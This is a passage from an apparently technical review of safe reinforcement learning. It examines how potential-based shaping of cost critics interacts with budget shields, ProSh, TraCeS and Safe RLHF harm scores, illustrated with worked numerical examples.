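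In deterministic environments, they subtract the measured cost at every step, as in the formula for b_(t+1). A shaped critic would then produce the false margin of +3.33.

This update doesn't work when outcomes are random. Suppose an action costs nothing now and leads, with equal probability, to a state with an unavoidable cost of 10 or to one with no further cost. Without discounting, its Q_C* is 5, so it passes with a budget of 5. In half of all runs, the agent then faces a cost of 10 with 5 units left. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a soft update, which changes the budget to

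V_C*(s′) + (b − Q_C*(s, a))/γ,

where V_C* is the lowest achievable future cost from a state. In the example, the new budget is 10 after the bad outcome and 0 after the good one, so the average is still 5. The starting budget is V_C*(s0) + d − E[V_C*(s0)].

The soft update does not use measured cost. Shaping the critic lowers V_C*(s′) by Φ(s′) and Q_C*(s, a) by Φ(s), so a budget that was lower by Φ(s) before the step is lower by Φ(s′) after it, as the rule requires. The only possible error is in the starting budget, which shaping makes too high by E[Φ(s0)] unless the limit d is lowered by that amount. The average is the right shift here because V_C*(s0) already adjusts for the individual start state. For example, if the limit stayed at 7, the short route would pass with a shaped estimate of 7, although its real cost is 9.

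Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy restricted in this way meets the budget on average. One step of the proof assumes that an action's immediate cost never exceeds its Q_C*, which can fail when shaping makes later costs negative. The conclusion still holds with a shifted limit, because the shield then allows the same actions as without shaping. Their training procedure draws random budgets between Q_C*(s, a) and the largest possible total, and with shaping both ends of that range would have to fall by Φ(s).

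The method's average cost was within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks tested. Across the nine driving tasks, it used an average of 81% of the budget and achieved a normalised reward of 0.69, while CDT, an earlier method, used 80% and achieved 0.42. Costs varied widely around these averages. In one button-pressing task, the average cost was 79% of the limit, with a standard deviation of 210%.

They also trained a policy to navigate a ship, using about two years of traffic records from the Singapore Strait and counting it as a cost to come within 555 metres of another vessel. The policy's rate of such encounters was 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains, and it reached its destination in 88% of runs. A rival method had a rate of 11% but never reached the destination.

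### Blocking an action or making it less likely

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield to an agent with frozen parameters, which adapts to a new task only by using the record of its earlier episodes. The shield subtracts measured costs from the budget without discounting and compares the remainder with the highest estimate from several cost critics. A potential lowers every critic's estimate by Φ(s), so the highest estimate also falls by Φ(s).

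They test a hard shield and a soft shield. The hard shield blocks every action whose estimate exceeds the budget. If every estimate exceeds the budget, it picks the action with the lowest one. The soft shield, their default, multiplies an action's weight by e^(−x), where x is the amount by which its estimate exceeds the budget.

Suppose the agent is in h with 3 units of budget left. It can leave at a cost of 10 or use the emergency exit at a cost of 1, and its policy gives each action a probability of 50%. With the original critic, the soft shield reduces the probability of the action that costs 10 to about 0.1%. With a shaped critic, neither cost estimate exceeds the budget, so the probability stays at 50%. The hard shield would fail in the same way.

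Smaller potentials leave the soft shield's action probabilities unchanged in some states. If every action is over budget both before and after shaping, shaping multiplies all the weights by the same factor, e^(Φ(s)), which cancels when the shield normalizes them into probabilities. The probabilities become distorted once shaping brings an action's cost estimate below the budget.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the best margin at the next step is at least the margin of the chosen action minus two error terms. One reflects errors in predicting the next state. The other, the Bellman error, is the measured cost plus the next estimate minus the current estimate, whenever that is positive. With a shaped critic that is otherwise perfect, the Bellman error equals the drop in potential. When the agent leaves h by the costly way, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the margin falls from +3 to −7. The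 theorem still holds, but a positive margin no longer gives much assurance. A designer who logs the Bellman error with measured costs would notice the mistake. Kwon and colleagues stress that their theorem does not certify the safety of the whole system.

They compared the shielded agent with SCARED, the method that supplies its policy, on 100 test tasks in each of five environments. The table gives averages over the adaptation episodes for three of those environments.

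| Environment | Return, SCARED | Return, shielded | Cost, SCARED | Cost, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| SafetyAnt | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In the other two environments, the shielded agent at first incurred more cost than SCARED, but less after a few episodes. The low return on SafetyHalfCheetah may come from poor predictions, since errors in predicting the next state were largest there. When the budget varied, the agent exceeded it only when it was near zero, where small errors in the critic matter most. Budgets in the last two environments of the table ranged from 0 to 5, so even a potential of 2 would have been a large error there.

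### Mixing in the safest action

A shield that blocks actions outright can also exclude the best policy. In the running example, the short route has a Q_C* of 9, so Brahmanage and Kumar's method would always take the long route and earn 6, whereas the best policy earns 7.33.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, avoid this by applying the shield to the probabilities of actions. The policy assigns each action a share of risk, meaning the expected future cost it may incur after that action. The shield raises each share to at least the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. If the average share t is still above the budget x, the shield mixes in the safest action with probability

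λ = (t − x)/(t − q),

where q is the safest action's estimated cost. This is the formula from the implementation. The formal definitions contain further factors of γ that don't agree with each other.

Suppose the policy in the running example always proposes the short route. Then t = 9, q = 0 and x = 3, so λ = 2/3, and the agent takes the short route with probability 1/3, which is optimal. With a shaped critic, t = 7 and q = −2. If x stays at 3, λ falls to 4/9. The agent then takes the short route with probability 5/9 at a real cost of 5, as it would under a Lagrangian method with an unshifted limit. Lowering x to 1 restores λ to 2/3 and the probability of taking the short route to 1/3.

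The critic determines later budgets, much as in the soft update of Brahmanage and Kumar, so shaping the critic again causes an error only in the initial budget. ProSh also allows negative budgets, which shaping may produce.

A theorem in the paper bounds the expected cost by the starting budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error. This bound is much too loose for an unshifted potential. If the potential of 10 in h is treated as an error, the bound allows an excess of 200, but the actual excess is 2. The bound is also loose for ordinary errors. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10, which is as high as the limit in four of the paper's six test tasks.

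The experiments are more encouraging. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that ProSh stayed within its cost limit throughout training on two running robots. On two tasks where a robot drives in circles, it stayed within the limit after a few steps. In two harder navigation tasks, its average cost was below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. PPO-Sauté was safer on those two tasks but earned almost no reward. Each result comes from three runs.

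### Which data fix the level of a learned cost

A designer who knows Φ can always add it back. But when a program learns the cost from people, the learned cost may contain a potential that nobody chose. Skalse and colleagues prove which potentials different kinds of data cannot rule out. Their theorems assume unlimited data and are stated for rewards, but they apply equally to costs. The last two columns of the table list the consequences for limits.

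| Data | Potentials left open | Total cost of a run | Future cost from a later state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions of a demonstrator who makes random mistakes | Any | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Same value in all start states | Fixed up to a constant | Not fixed |
| Exact totals of complete runs | Zero in all start states | Fixed | Not fixed |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | None | Fixed | Fixed |

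In the running example, the totals of 9 and 0 fit either a cost of 10 for leaving h or a cost of 9 for entering it. Both versions give the right answer for a budget on the total, but the estimated future cost from h is 10 in the first and 0 in the second. A shield that tests actions in h would therefore block or allow the exit depending on which version the program learned.

Comparing parts of runs removes this freedom because a part can be a single step or empty. An empty part has a total of zero, so comparing it with the step out of h shows whether that step has a cost. People make more mistakes when two totals are close, so the size of the difference can be inferred from the rate of mistakes. Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of this noise. Without any noise, comparisons give only the order of the totals, which isn't enough to apply a numerical limit.

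A budget also complicates learning the reward from behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, when experts value randomness, a learner can ignore the cost limit and explain their behaviour by the true reward minus the multiplier times the cost. In the running example, leaving aside the value of randomness, this would be the reward minus 4/9 of the cost. If the limit later rises from 3 to 12, the agent should always take the short route, but both routes are still worth 6 under the learned reward.

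The paper proves that a learned reward carries over to new transition probabilities and new limits only if the learner has recovered it up to a constant. Recovering it up to a potential is not enough. A cost must be recovered exactly, because even a constant difference changes the total.

### Fixing zero with safety labels

Language models provide a practical case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a model learns scores that predict their choices. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one score for helpfulness and another for harm, which serves as the cost. Under the usual model of comparisons, the probability that people judge response y to be more harmful than response z is

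σ(C(y) − C(z)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to the costs of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. If the prompt is the start state, this number corresponds to −Φ(s0). People never compare responses to different prompts, so each prompt can have its own number, which allows even more freedom than the comparisons of complete runs in the table. Because these numbers are arbitrary, a limit on such a cost would have no fixed meaning.

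Dai and colleagues removed this freedom with a second kind of label. Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The training loss is lower when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. They interpret this as comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. This imaginary response plays the same role as the empty part of a run, and a limit of zero now separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

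*Safe RLHF* limits the average cost of responses, with an adjustable offset, because the preferred requirement, a cost of at most zero for every response, proved hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their sign. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero although one response in ten is harmful. *Safe RLHF* also uses the term "reward shaping", citing the 1999 paper, for a fixed weighting of helpfulness and harm, which is not potential-based and changes the best policy.

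The later paper *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also uses zero as the reference cost. It assumes that every prompt has some response with a cost of exactly zero and calls a response safe only if its cost is at most zero.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the extra labels distort the scores. In its example, a safe response has a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one 2.609, so both are already on the correct side of zero. The paper reports a loss of 11.7 without the safety labels and 12.2 with them, and argues that such large penalties drive training too far. These losses seem to be wrong, because the paper lists the safer response first in each pair, whereas Dai and colleagues list the more harmful one first. With the original order, the loss is about 0.03 without the labels and 0.44 with them. The objection is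 still partly right, because the labels account for most of that 0.44 and keep pushing the scores away from zero, which changes the average that the constraint limits.

### Step costs from labels on whole runs

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, study robots for which neither the cost nor the budget is known. They have only labels that mark a run, or part of one, as safe or unsafe. Their simpler model learns a cost for every step together with a budget, and estimates the probability that a run is safe as

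σ(budget − total cost).

They point out that adding the same number to the budget and the total leaves this probability unchanged. Undiscounted shaping does this if the potential is the same in every start state and zero at the end, so learning the costs and budget together accounts for the budget shift. The result is misleading if a designer replaces the learned budget with a limit from elsewhere or uses the learned costs to test actions in a particular state.

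Labels on the beginnings of runs help determine the step costs. In an undiscounted version of the running example, a run that has just entered h has incurred no cost, so its label is "safe". A model that assigns a cost of 10 to entering h and 0 to leaving it would wrongly predict "unsafe". Requiring costs to be non-negative, as Low and Kumar do in their main model, would not exclude this mistake, because 10 and 0 are both non-negative.

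The main model, TraCeS, does not learn a budget. It estimates the probability P_t that the first t steps are safe, and the cost of the next step is

log P_t − log P_(t+1).

This is an undiscounted potential difference, where the potential is −log P_t and the agent's state includes a summary of the run so far. Since P_0 is 1, the potential starts at zero, and the step costs over a run of T steps add up to −log P_T. The constraint therefore depends only on the final potential, and following the usual advice to set that potential to zero would remove the constraint.

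TraCeS limits the average of this total to −log 0.9, or about 0.105. If the estimates are accurate, this ensures that at least 90% of runs are safe. But Low and Kumar's final constraint discounts the step costs, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose P_t falls from 1 to 0.5 at step 200 in every run. The undiscounted total is 0.69, far above the limit, but at γ = 0.99 the discounted total is only about 0.093, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though half of its runs are unsafe.

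TraCeS kept the average real cost below the true limit of 25 on all 12 simulated control tasks. The simpler model failed to do so on at least six, with an average cost of 284 on one hopping robot. Adding the same number to both the budget and the total doesn't change which runs are within the learned budget, so the freedom to do this can't alone explain the failures. In the eight tasks with the most detailed results, TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task. A script supplied the labels, so they had none of the mistakes people would make.

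Each violation has a real cost of 1, but most of the learned cost falls in the few steps after the total passes 25, because the label changes there. An agent that checked single steps against the learned cost would get only a weak signal from the first 24 violations.
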